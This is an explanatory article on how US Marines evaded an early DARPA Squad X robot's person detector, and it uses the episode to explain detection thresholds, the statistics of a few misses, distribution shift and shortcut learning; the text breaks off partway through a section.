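# How US Marines evaded a DARPA robot's person detector, and what the episode shows

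## The test, the robot and how a person detector works

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. In the mid-2010s it began Squad X, a program to equip infantry squads with robots and sensors that would warn them of nearby threats. For one early test, US Marines walked in front of a robot for six days so that its software could learn to detect people. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded, using methods that included somersaults, a cardboard box and a fir tree. The defense analyst Paul Scharre made the story public in early 2023 in his book *Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Writers on military AI have since cited it as evidence that such systems are brittle, meaning that they work well on inputs like those they learned from but can fail badly on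 others.

### The six days and the seventh

Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, the Army officer who managed Squad X. Root had been an Apache helicopter pilot for nearly a decade and held a doctorate in aerospace engineering from MIT, according to DARPA's biography, *Philip Root*. He later directed DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, and in October 2025 he became chief technology officer of the company GRVTY, according to WashingtonExec's *GRVTY Taps Dr. Phil Root as CTO to Advance Mission-driven Innovation* (2025). Scharre is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre previously led a reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, then made policy at the Pentagon and led the working group that drafted its directive on autonomy in weapons, according to CNAS's staff biography, *Paul Scharre*.

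Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* is the fullest press account of the test. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to supply it with data. On the seventh day, the robot sat in the middle of a traffic circle, and the Marines had to approach it from a long way off. Any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win. "I wanted to see, game on, what would happen," Root told Scharre.

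Two Marines somersaulted for 300 meters. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root remembered hearing them giggle the whole time. Another stripped a fir tree and walked toward the robot behind the branches. According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, which reproduced an excerpt from the book, this was Root's favorite, and little of the Marine showed except his smile. The press retellings describe what only these five of the eight Marines did, but they quote Root as saying that "not a single one got detected."

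"The AI had been trained to detect humans walking," Scharre writes in his book, in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), and the Marines showed it something else. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system learned from and the inputs it receives in use. All the details of the contest come from Root's recollection, as Scharre recorded it.

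### What Squad X was for

DARPA started Squad X because infantry on foot mostly cannot carry the radar, good cameras and guided weapons that vehicles and aircraft can, or cannot operate them under field conditions. The program's first part, Squad X Core Technologies, aimed to shrink this equipment. DARPA's *SXCT* lists four areas of work: precise weapons, disruption of enemy communications and drones, sensing, and robots that help a squad keep track of its own positions without GPS. A person detector falls under sensing, which aimed to "detect potential threats at a squad-relevant operational pace." DARPA's summary page for the whole program describes that pace as walking with occasional bursts of speed, so a robot moving with a squad could not rely on a long, steady look at each scene.

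In December 2015, DARPA gave first-phase contracts to nine organizations, including Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and SRI International (*Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities*, 2015). The program manager at the time, Major Christopher Orlowski, wanted squads to be able to locate friendly forces and threats in near real time. He told the trade magazine National Defense about extending a squad's field of view, possibly with acoustic or visual sensors.

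In the second part, Squad X Experimentation, Marines tried prototypes fitted with the resulting tools at Twentynine Palms, a training base in the California desert. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes the first week-long series of tests, which involved two contractors. Lockheed Martin's autonomous robots used their sensors to find enemy positions, so that Marines could aim a 40mm grenade before the enemy noticed them moving. CACI's system searched for radio signals, so it would not have detected a person who carried no transmitter. Army Times (2018) noted that the agency's release gave no detailed examples of the gear.

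DARPA disclosed more about the next round. In early 2019, squads testing the Lockheed Martin system moved between open desert and mock city blocks while ground and air robots scouted ahead and watched the flanks. The robots carried combinations of ground radar, camera-based sensing and electronic surveillance tools, some live and some simulated, according to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019). Squad members received the findings on handheld devices. Root said there that a human would be involved in any lethal action, so the robots were used to warn and inform.

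Root gave other interviewers a longer list of sensors. He told Fox News about night-vision and infrared equipment as well as radar, and the outlet gave the example of a radar contact prompting a nearby drone to collect video. Root told the journalist Stone, in *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, about ground robots that had learned to recognize doors and windows and watch them first, since a person is likely to appear there with little warning. The same robots used infrared to see into shadow and combined it with motion data.

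The robot in the traffic circle may have had several of these sensors or only a camera. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to "an early prototype test" within Squad X Core Technologies, which suggests a simpler robot than the 2019 machines. But neither DARPA's pages nor the retellings of the book establish which sensors the robot used or which contractor built it. Task & Purpose used "security camera" in its headline but only "sensor" in describing the approach.

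This gap limits how well anyone can explain the result. Cardboard blocks visible light and, for a while, hides body heat from an infrared camera, but much of a radar signal passes straight through it. A Marine disguised as a fir tree should register on any motion sensor when crossing a road. All three tricks are easy to understand if the robot had only a camera and software that judged one image at a time. If it also had radar and motion sensing, the Marines defeated much more than an image classifier.

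### From training images to an alert

A person detector is software that takes sensor data, usually camera images, and marks where it finds people. The details of the robot's software are not public, but camera-based detectors of the period mostly worked in similar ways.

To train a person detector, people first draw a rectangle around every person in a collection of images. These labeled images are the training data. A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, takes in an image and outputs its own rectangles. A formula measures how far these are from the human-drawn ones. The training procedure then changes the adjustable values slightly to reduce this error, and repeats the process over the whole collection many times.

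No one gives the network a definition of a person, so it ends up responding to whatever visual patterns distinguish the rectangles from the background in those particular images. If the images show people walking, the useful patterns probably include an upright outline much taller than it is wide, a head above shoulders, and legs that open and close. Root told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but "a human when walking looks different than a human standing," and a human with a weapon looks different again.

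A camera that recorded ten frames a second for eight hours a day would have collected about 1.7 million frames in six days. If all of them showed Marines walking upright, the last million would have added little to the first few thousand, and none would have shown a Marine upside down. Root came to think that data was the central problem for the whole field. In *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, an article from AFCEA, the military electronics association, he argued that military systems should learn from data the Defense Department collects and owns, whereas companies normally rely on their own data or on public data. The final Squad X experiment alone produced nearly a terabyte of data.

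After training, the network is run on new images. Some designs first pick out regions that might contain an object and then classify each one. Others, such as the widely used YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), process the whole image in a single pass, which suits a robot that has to react quickly. Both kinds produce candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score is higher when the contents of the box look more like the training examples of a person. A score of 0.9 can mean roughly a 90 percent chance that somebody is there, if the image is much like the training data and the developers have checked the scores against results. For a kind of image that wasn't in the training data, there is no guarantee that the score matches the actual probability.

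The system then raises an alert for each box that scores above a threshold and discards the rest. This can produce two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system doesn't report a person who is present. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when it raises an alert and no person is there. Suppose a robot's camera captures the eight things listed here. The scores are invented.

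| In view of the camera | Person present? | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine walking in the open | Yes | 0.94 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Marine walking behind a low wall | Yes | 0.58 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Signpost in shadow | No | 0.45 | No alert | False alarm | False alarm |
| Marine in mid-somersault | Yes | 0.31 | Miss | Alert | Alert |
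| Marine behind fir branches | Yes | 0.18 | Miss | Miss | Alert |
| Real fir tree | No | 0.16 | No alert | No alert | False alarm |
| Two Marines under a box | Yes | 0.04 | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Empty box | No | 0.04 | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| **Misses / false alarms** | | | **3 / 0** | **2 / 1** | **1 / 2** |

A developer who tested this detector only on walking Marines and ordinary street furniture would see the first three rows, and a threshold of 0.50 would look perfect. All three tricks fall below it. A threshold of 0.25 catches the somersault and reports the signpost as well. At 0.10 the Marine behind the branches sets off an alert, and so does a real fir tree. The box is a different matter. From outside, a box with two Marines in it looks almost the same as an empty one, so a detector that judges single images gives both nearly the same score, and no threshold can tell them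 apart. (A box that creeps across a traffic circle is suspicious, but only to a system that compares one image with the next.)

The order of the three tricks in the table is a guess. Somersaulting might score highest because it leaves a Marine's head, limbs and uniform in plain view, but a detector that relied heavily on upright posture could give the fir tree trick a higher score.

Researchers count these errors by a fixed procedure, which *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and occlusion affect pedestrian detection, sets out in full. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) first discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold, and repeats the exercise at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. It then compares each remaining box with the human-drawn ones by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. A result of at least 0.5 counts as a match, so a box around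 exactly the top half of a person just qualifies. The miss rate is the number of people missed divided by the number of people present:

miss rate = misses ÷ (correct detections + misses)

If the two Marines under the box count as one target, the miss rate in the invented table is 3 in 5 at a threshold of 0.50, 2 in 5 at 0.25 and 1 in 5 at 0.10.

Despite those figures, developers may choose a high threshold even for a system meant to protect soldiers, because the detector processes so many images. At ten frames a second, even one false alarm per thousand frames comes to 36 an hour, and a squad that gets a false warning every couple of minutes will soon ignore the robot. Civilian developers also have to limit false alarms. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) reports rejecting a threshold of 0.2 to limit false positives and getting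 better results at 0.6.

Safety researchers sometimes choose a detector's threshold by minimizing missed people first. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) finds the threshold with the lowest miss rate for foreground pedestrians, ideally zero, and then counts the "ghost detections", or false detections of people, per image at that setting. But the method chooses its threshold using a particular set of test images, so a miss rate of zero can be relied on only for people who look like those in the images. If DARPA's team had tuned the robot this way on the six days of walking, they could have chosen a threshold that detected every walker and still missed all the tumbling Marines.

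Many systems add a tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next and may require several in a row before it raises an alert. This requirement removes most false alarms caused by a flicker of light or a single odd frame, but it also helps an intruder whose score rarely crosses the threshold. Suppose a Marine somersaults 300 meters at half a meter per second, in view of a camera that takes ten frames a second. The camera would record 6,000 frames in ten minutes. If each frame had an independent 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold, there would be about 60 detections, and a system that alerted on any single frame would almost certainly catch the Marine. A system that required three in a row would catch the Marine less than 1 percent of the time. If the chance per frame were 10 percent, the same three-in-a-row rule would catch the Marine more than 99 percent of the time.

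Real frames are not independent, which affects the tricks differently. Someone doing somersaults comes up onto their feet between rolls and may look like a crouching or standing person for several frames in a row, giving a tracker the run of detections it needs. A cardboard box looks much the same throughout, so a low detection score tends to stay low. On this reasoning, the somersaults are the most surprising of the three successes, at least if the robot was watching continuously.

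Distance does not explain the result either. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view would show a standing adult about 10 pixels tall at 300 meters, which gives a detector very little to work with. At 30 meters the same adult would be about 100 pixels tall. Because the Marines had to touch the robot, each of them came within the range where a camera has its best view, unless the camera was pointing elsewhere.

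When a detection gets through, the robot reports it to a person. Root told Stone that the operator clicks on a map and sees the motion the robot picked up, a still image, and any weapon it found. A Marine can dismiss a false alarm about a signpost by glancing at the image. A miss produces no message, so the squad would have had no image of the cardboard box, although any of them would have understood what it showed.

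## How well the story is documented, and what eight undetected Marines can prove

Almost everything publicly known about the contest comes from Paul Scharre's interview with one participant, Phil Root. No DARPA report on the test has surfaced, nor has an account by any of the Marines or a second account by Root.

Root is a fairly good witness because he ran the program, spoke on the record, and had no obvious reason to invent a failure of his own robot. But he was probably speaking from memory, perhaps years later. Task & Purpose gives his title as deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, a post he held from June 2019 to February 2022, according to DARPA. If Scharre used the title Root held when they spoke, the interview took place between those dates. People who retell a funny episode tend to drop the dull parts, so the three Marines whose methods never appear may have done something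 less funny.

The passage became public six weeks before the book. On January 18, 2023, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, posted an excerpt on Twitter with the line "These aren't the marines you're looking for." By the next day, people were making memes of it, mostly about the box, according to Know Your Meme's *The Marines Once Beat AI Detection By Hiding In Cardboard Boxes* (2023). The hero of the Metal Gear video games also hides from guards in a cardboard box, so gaming sites covered the story too. PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* quotes the passage at the greatest length.

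Two outlets added their own reporting. Task & Purpose interviewed Scharre for a January 24 article, and Business Insider got a statement from DARPA. Most of the others seem to have worked from Joshi's post. That would explain why HotHardware attributed the story to an unknown source named "Phil", since the passage from the book calls Root by his first name.

The story circulated again in August 2025, apparently through a rewrite of the Task & Purpose article with the same photograph. The many retellings all come from one source, so they don't independently confirm the story.

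### How the retellings differ

The press versions disagree on several details. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) attributes the test to the Army instead of DARPA. Cryer's *Two marines fooled a military AI using a classic Metal Gear Solid* (2023) describes the robot as a targeting system. *The AI Battlefield* (2023), from Scharre's former university, WashU, gives a different distance.

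| Retelling | What the Marines evaded | What the Marine did with the tree | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer | An "AI machine" in a traffic circle | "Walked like a fir tree" (Root's words) | None of substance |
| Task & Purpose | A "security camera" in the headline, a "sensor" in the text | Held it in front while approaching; elsewhere, stood behind it | None of substance |
| Business Insider | A robot | Carried branches and pretended to be a tree | The Marines devised the game and placed the robot |
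| PetaPixel | Several "security cameras" | Stood behind trees; further down, walked like a fir | The Army ran the test |
| Know Your Meme | A "detection system" | Dressed up as a fir tree | A week of training |
| Cryer | An "AI targeting system" | Not mentioned | All eight covered 300 meters |
| HotHardware | A motion-detection system | Walked as a tree | Root is only "Phil" |
| WashU | An "AI sensor" | Not mentioned | 300 yards (274 meters); a week of training |

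Some of these changes affect what the story means. A human sentry might also miss a Marine who stands still behind a tree, which is ordinary cover, but a fir tree walking across a traffic circle would fool hardly any sentry, which is why Root enjoyed it. "Targeting system" implies a weapon that chooses whom to shoot, but DARPA wanted the robot to warn a squad that people were approaching. If the robot was a motion detector, as HotHardware assumed, its failure to detect a moving box and a moving tree would be much stranger than the failure Scharre describes.

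Accounts also seem to differ on who set up the contest. Business Insider describes it as a game the Marines thought up after their training duties. The press piece *DARPA dweebs spent 6 days training a robot to detect humans* quotes the book: "They parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle," after which "the Marines had to approach it." "They" most naturally means DARPA's team. Root's remark that he wanted to see what would happen also suggests that he arranged it. A program manager who arranges a test usually makes sure the equipment is running, so this reading makes the result somewhat more credible.

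The retellings differ on who explained the failure. Business Insider credits Scharre with the sentence about an AI trained to detect walking humans, not somersaulting ones, while PetaPixel credits Root. PC Gamer's quotation has a stray closing quotation mark at the end of the sentence, so either man could be the source. The attribution matters because Root ran the program and would have been describing its training data, whereas Scharre would have been interpreting Root's anecdote. Root's account of the six days probably supports that interpretation.

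### What DARPA and Root have said elsewhere

The nearest thing to a second source is the DARPA spokesperson who wrote to Business Insider. The spokesperson hadn't read the book but recognized the test, and neither confirmed nor disputed the eight misses or the methods. The spokesperson added that in the next experiment the team "demonstrated a detection ability that exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment." DARPA didn't give figures or say whether anyone tried a cardboard box again.

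Root gave a more mixed account of the program, which left out the traffic circle, to SIGNAL, the magazine of AFCEA, as Squad X was ending. By then Lockheed Martin's robots had become a testbed for AI components, and Root didn't expect troops to use them in combat any time soon. Adding and removing components was hard because they could contradict one another. Root's team had also expected squads with AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Instead, the squads with AI planned further ahead, and the opposing force decided faster because it was always reacting.

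Root described to SIGNAL a related trial, in which his team put AI on drones and tested whether it could pick out Marines wearing various camouflage patterns in various surroundings. Marines in some of the patterns "blended into the background." Ordinary uniforms are designed to fool human eyes, and wearing them requires no knowledge of the software. This suggests that simple concealment caused trouble for Squad X's detectors on more than one occasion. The evidence is thin, because Root gave no detection rates and "blended" could describe what a person saw in the footage. Root's own point was that such data is costly to collect. The trial produced gigabytes of it, which a company could recreate only by obtaining the same uniforms and visiting the same places.

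Scharre told Task & Purpose that AI is advancing rapidly and that the result doesn't indicate what AI could do in 2023. Scharre also said in the interview that there will always be "edge cases" and that military opponents will keep looking for them. That may well be right, but the failure of one early prototype isn't enough to establish it.

### When and where it happened

Neither the press accounts nor DARPA's statement gives a date. The spokesperson placed the test in Squad X Core Technologies, whose first contracts date from December 2015. Lockheed Martin received $10.6 million for the second phase in September 2016, according to DSIAC's *DARPA Goes to Next Phase of Squad-X* (2016). Christopher Orlowski was still the program manager when the first contracts were awarded, and DARPA (2018) names Root as the manager by November 2018. If Root arranged the contest while in charge, it most likely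 took place between 2016 and 2018. An anonymous commenter on an internet forum dated it to around 2017, which fits that range, but gave no source, so the date is unconfirmed.

The fir tree is a small clue to where the contest took place. DARPA held the Squad X tests it publicized in 2018 and 2019 at Twentynine Palms, in the Mojave Desert, where firs don't grow wild. So the contest probably happened somewhere else, and probably before those tests. This inference is weak if Root calls any evergreen a "fir".

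Footage may exist, but DARPA has not published any. Root told Scharre that "you can see his smile" when describing the Marine in the branches, using the present tense as people often do when they describe a picture.

### What eight misses can prove

Suppose that Root's account is accurate in every detail. The robot then had eight chances to detect a Marine and took none of them. A detection rate of zero would explain this, but so would a somewhat higher rate and some luck. If the robot had a probability *p* of detecting each Marine, and the attempts were independent, the probability of missing all eight would be (1 − *p*)⁸. Statisticians commonly ask how high *p* could be before such a run became very unlikely, meaning that it would happen less than 5 percent of the time:

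(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

This value is called the 95 percent upper bound. The result is compatible with a robot that detects anywhere from none to three in ten such Marines. A robot that detected one in five would miss all eight about 17 percent of the time.

However, the attempts were almost certainly not independent. Two Marines under one box are a single target, and a second somersaulting Marine adds little evidence if the same software has just missed the first in the same light. The fewer independent attempts there were, the less the result rules out.

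| What counts as one attempt | Attempts | 95% upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each Marine | 8 | 31% |
| Each Marine, but the box as one target | 7 | 35% |
| Each known tactic | 3 | 63% |
| The whole day | 1 | 95% |

The row for three tactics is slightly different because it concerns how many tactics of this kind the robot would catch. Even if it caught half of them, it would miss all three one time in eight. The last row applies if one cause, such as glare on the lens or a crashed program, lay behind every miss, because the contest would then be a single event involving eight people.

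These bounds are loose, but the result still refutes some claims. If the robot caught 90 percent of intruders whatever they did, the probability of eight independent misses would be one in 100 million. If the eight misses are counted as only three, one for each tactic, the probability is one in 1,000. One well-attested miss is enough to disprove a claim that the robot would catch every intruder.

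The contest can't show how often the failure happens, partly because the Marines chose their own methods. They had spent six days in front of the robot and knew they would win by getting past it. The eight attempts are therefore a sample of what clever people do when they want to beat this machine, whereas an ordinary intruder might have walked normally.

The overall detection rate depends on how many intruders use each method of approach. A detector might catch 95 percent of walkers and nobody in a box. If one intruder in a hundred uses a box, it catches 94 percent of all intruders, and its owner has little reason to worry. If the trick becomes known and half of them use boxes, the same detector catches 47.5 percent. For a military user, proof that the weakness exists can matter more than an estimate of how often intruders currently exploit it, because an enemy who learns of it can exploit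 it more often.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody has reported how well the robot detected people walking on the seventh day. The usual explanation assumes that it would have caught a Marine who simply walked up to it, and after six days of training on walkers, it probably would have. But if it missed walkers too, the somersaults and the box made no difference. Knowing how the other three Marines approached could settle this. If any of them walked up in plain view and got through, the detector didn't work. The usual explanation looks stronger if all three used disguises of their own.

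The detection threshold and false-alarm rate are also missing, so we can't tell whether a lower threshold would have caught some of the Marines. If the robot missed all eight while raising false alarms every few minutes, its problem would have been much deeper than a threshold set too high.

### A comparison with the tank story

People who teach machine learning have long told another story about a military detector. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to distinguish photographs of woods with tanks from photographs of woods without them. It did very well until researchers tried it on new pictures, when it failed completely. Someone then noticed that all the tank pictures came from sunny days and all the others from cloudy ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

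Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer who criticized AI, printed this version in 1992 and already called it a legend. The essayist Gwern Branwen later collected dozens of tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The details vary widely, including whose tanks they were and whether the pictures differed in weather or time of day. Branwen found no original report of such a failure. The story may have started with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in the 1960s about a network that detected tanks and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If so, people later retold his suggestion as an experimental result.

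The Marines' story has much better support. It has a named witness who was in charge, a program with public contracts, and an agency that recognized the test when a reporter asked. Anyone can also check a retelling against a printed text. This matters because, within two weeks of Joshi's post, the story was being told with security cameras instead of a robot and with the Marine behind the tree.

The two stories do share one weakness. Each includes an explanation of what the network had learned, but no one has published an examination of either network to check it. Root can vouch that the Marines got through, but the explanation that they succeeded because the robot had been trained only on people walking is a hypothesis. Its best support comes from what researchers know about how such networks learn.

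## What learning theory says about the failure

The usual explanation for the detector's failure is distribution shift, a difference between training and use in how often inputs occur or in which labels are correct. Let x be an input, such as the part of a camera image inside one candidate box, and let y be its correct label, "person" or "no person". The probability distribution P(x) describes how often each input occurs in training, and Q(x) describes how often it occurs in use.

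In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. A picture of a somersaulting Marine shows a person whether it was taken on the first day or the seventh. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, list other kinds of shift. The share of each label can change, as when a street fills with people. The correct label for a given input can also change, which many researchers call concept shift. For example, the correct label for a picture of a closed cardboard box is normally "no person", but not when Marines are hiding in boxes.

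### Reweighting the training data

Engineers who know how P and Q differ can often correct for the difference without collecting much new data. The standard method is importance weighting, which *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) credits to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. Each training example counts Q(x)/P(x) times. If people behind walls are twice as common in use as in training, each training image of one counts double. The weighted errors on the training data then average out to the error in use:

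average error in use = average over training data of [Q(x)/P(x) × error on x]

This works only if every input that occurs in use could also have occurred in training. A distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce. Where Q(x) is above zero and P(x) is zero, the weight is undefined, and there is no training example to apply it to. The figures below are invented.

| How the person approaches | Share in training | Share in use | Weight | Miss rate |
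|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in the open | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Walking behind a low wall | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20% |
| Somersaulting | 0% | 20% | Undefined | 95% |

The weighted training data give a miss rate of 0.8 × 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 2 × 20% = 8.8 percent. The actual rate in use is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 95% = 27.8 percent. The difference is the last term, for the somersaults, which the weighted estimate omits. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is always too low in such cases, for any classifier, as long as the measure of error is never exactly zero.

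They also tried importance weighting on simulated red and blue points that filled four squares. The training data came from only the left two squares, plus one labeled point in each of the four. Importance weighting did well with one arrangement of the colors and failed completely with another, so its success outside the training data was luck. Their own method, which adds the labeled points from the unfamiliar squares directly to the training data, worked both times. The equivalent for DARPA's team would have been adding a few labeled images of somersaults.

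Perhaps P was not quite zero, since a Marine may have tripped during the six days. Suppose one training image in 10,000 showed a Marine on the ground, and a quarter of the images in use do. Each of those training images would then need a weight of 2,500. At the frame rate assumed earlier, which gives about 1.7 million frames in all, they would amount to 17 seconds of video, so the whole correction would depend on footage of one fall.

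Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, also point out that the training data define no labeling rule outside the training support, so nobody can check from the data whether the rule has stayed the same there. People already know that a somersaulting Marine is still a person, but the lack of a defined rule causes real trouble with the cardboard box.

### How much error a shift can cause

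Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known limit on the damage from a shift. It applies to every classifier h in a class H, for example every possible setting of one neural network's adjustable values:

error in use ≤ error on training inputs + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

In their notation, with P and Q for the two distributions, this is ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

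The term d measures how much the training inputs differ from the inputs in use, judged by how classifiers in H label them. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on training inputs and at some rate on inputs in use, and d is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. For example, if one detector in H responds to upright outlines and another to heads and hands, they agree about almost every walker and disagree about almost every tumbler, so d is large.

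The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two distributions. It is small if one detector could handle both walkers and tumblers, given suitable training.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree in use. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on training inputs plus ½ d. Their rate of disagreement on training inputs is at most the sum of their errors on those inputs. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

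If d and λ are both small, a classifier with low error in training will also have low error in use. Engineers can estimate d without labels by training another classifier to tell the old images from the new ones. But they need images from the new setting, so DARPA's team would have needed footage of the somersaults before the contest. To estimate λ, they would have needed labels as well. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that matching the inputs more closely may not help if λ is large, because then no single classifier does well in both settings.

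If the two supports do not overlap, a flexible enough class can separate them perfectly, and d takes its maximum value of 2. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) shows that the limit then exceeds 100 percent. With a training error of 2 percent and a λ of 1 percent, the detector's error in use would be at most 103 percent, which guarantees nothing because no detector's error can exceed 100 percent. The limit doesn't predict that the detector will fail, and a detector trained on walkers might well recognize some tumblers.

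The bound is also weaker in practice than it looks. Ben-David and colleagues add a term for estimating d from a limited number of images, and this term grows with the flexibility of the class (its "VC dimension"). If the VC dimension were one million and the engineers had 1.7 million images from each setting, this term alone would be about 17, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. For large networks, the bound helps explain what can go wrong, but it can't be used to certify a robot.

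A generalization bound limits the average error over all inputs, and most of what a robot's camera records is background. If people appear in 1 percent of the candidate boxes, a detector that misses every person and raises no false alarms has an error of only 1 percent.

Recording the Marines for sixty days instead of six would not have solved the problem if they had still only walked. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that however small the class of rules and however large the training set, some division between training and test inputs makes the learner fail on some rule. This is because no learning method can distinguish two rules that agree on every observed input. Their example is a model that learns five-digit addition perfectly and then fails on six-digit numbers. They require the learner to recover the rule exactly, which is more than a squad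 needs from a robot, but they add that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. Someone still has to assume a connection between the inputs the learner has observed and those it hasn't.

### Shortcuts

Many rules for detecting people would have fitted the data from the six days of walking. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) offers an account of which rules networks tend to learn. It defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on data like the training data but fails under different conditions, where the rule the designers intended would have worked.

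Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. It could also have solved the original task by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the feature to use.

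Networks seem to favor whichever cue is easiest to learn. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of how vision models pick up traces of the camera that took a picture, summarizes research finding that networks rely on simple cues even when more informative but more complex ones are available. Training rewards only a reduction in error, so a simple cue that reduces it is enough. Geirhos and colleagues report that larger datasets rarely get rid of such shortcuts. Their examples include networks that recognize cows by the grass around them, and a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from a metal token in its X-rays and relied partly on how common pneumonia was there.

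A detector trained on walking Marines could have relied on shortcuts such as an upright outline, striding legs, the Marines' uniforms, or the place where they walked. If DARPA's team had tested it on a random tenth of the footage held out from training, a detector using any of these shortcuts would have passed, because the test images would have come from the same six days as the training images.

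If the detector relied on upright outlines, as the shortcut explanation holds, it should also have mistaken some upright objects for people, such as mannequins or narrow signposts. Geirhos and colleagues found this kind of error in networks that identified some abstract patterns as guitars with high certainty. The robot's false alarms would help test the shortcut explanation, but they haven't been published.

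Shortcuts alone do not explain why the robot reported no detection when it encountered something strange. Kang, Setlur and colleagues offer a possible reason in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). They tested networks on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs). The outputs tended to drift toward one constant answer, close to the best guess a network could make without using the input. Unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so fixed internal values determined more of the output.

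If a person detector had to guess without looking at the image, its best answer would be "no person". If one candidate box in 1,000 contains somebody, the best constant score is about 0.001, far below any useful threshold. If the detector fell back on that score when it saw a tumbling Marine, it would not report a person. However, Kang and colleagues tested image and text classifiers and models that predict numbers, not object detectors. They also found exceptions, including images altered on purpose to fool a network, and the guitar results show that networks can be very confident about strange inputs.

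### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Snow, dust or a new city can shift a detector's inputs, but an opponent deliberately looks for its weaknesses. The overall detection rate depends on the mix of intruders, as with the boxes earlier. A detector that catches 95% of walkers and 5% of tumblers would catch 94.1% of intruders on a test set in which 1% of them tumble (0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 5%), but only 5% if they all tumble.

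Average risk is the expected error over a fixed mix of inputs. The detector's score of 94.1 percent corresponds to an average risk of 5.9 percent, its overall miss rate. Worst-case risk is the error on the group the detector handles worst, here 95 percent. Ordinary training and testing focus on average risk, which can lead a buyer to choose the wrong detector. A second detector that caught 90 percent of walkers and 80 percent of tumblers would score only 89.9 percent on the same test, but it would catch more intruders overall if more than 6.25 percent of them tumbled.

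Developers can train a model to do better on the group where it performs worst. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such method, by Sagawa and colleagues, but notes that someone first has to label each example's group. A developer who never thinks of somersaults won't create a group for them. The paper also says that shortcut learning received little attention in robotics until recently, despite extensive work on it in computer vision.

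Taken literally, worst-case risk is too strict to be much use. If closed boxes count, all detectors that judge single images have nearly the same terrible worst case, so the measure can't rank them. A sensible version would consider only what an opponent could practically do. Few attackers who had to fight on arrival would tumble for 300 meters, which is slow and leaves people dizzy, but hiding behind branches is much easier.

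The two situations also differ in what happens after a repair. If snow causes misses, the team can add snowy images to the training data and expect fewer misses. But if the team adds images of somersaults, the next squad can switch to crawling. Q then depends on what the detector has learned to catch, so last month's misses are a poor guide to next month's.

Geirhos and colleagues describe computed attacks on a network as tests on the worst possible inputs for that particular model. The Marines improvised much cruder tricks that sounded likely to work. As far as anyone has reported, they had no access to the software and computed nothing. They may not have found the detector's worst inputs, but their tricks were enough to evade it.

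### Which tricks count as distribution shift

The book explains all three tricks by saying that the system had learned to detect humans walking. That explanation fits some of the tricks better than others.

Tumbling is the clearest case of covariate shift. The correct label is still a rectangle around the Marine, and the image still contains the evidence for it. The training data probably contained no somersaults, and adding some would probably have helped.

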